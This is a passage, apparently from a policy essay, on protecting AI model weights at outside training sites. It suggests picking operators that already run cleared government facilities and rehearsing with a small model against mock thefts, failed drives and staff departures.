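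Defence contractors and chip manufacturers have also had decades to learn from failures. TSMC opened in 1987 and the NISP is more than 30 years old. A training run lasts months, and the developer could lose the model in the first serious failure. A developer could gain some of that experience by choosing operators that already run cleared sites for governments. Their clearances wouldn't cover a private company's weights, but their guards and technicians would be used to strict security rules. The developer could also rehearse with a small model whose loss it could tolerate, and send out the valuable weights only after the operators have handled mock thefts, failed drives and staff departures without losing track of a copy.
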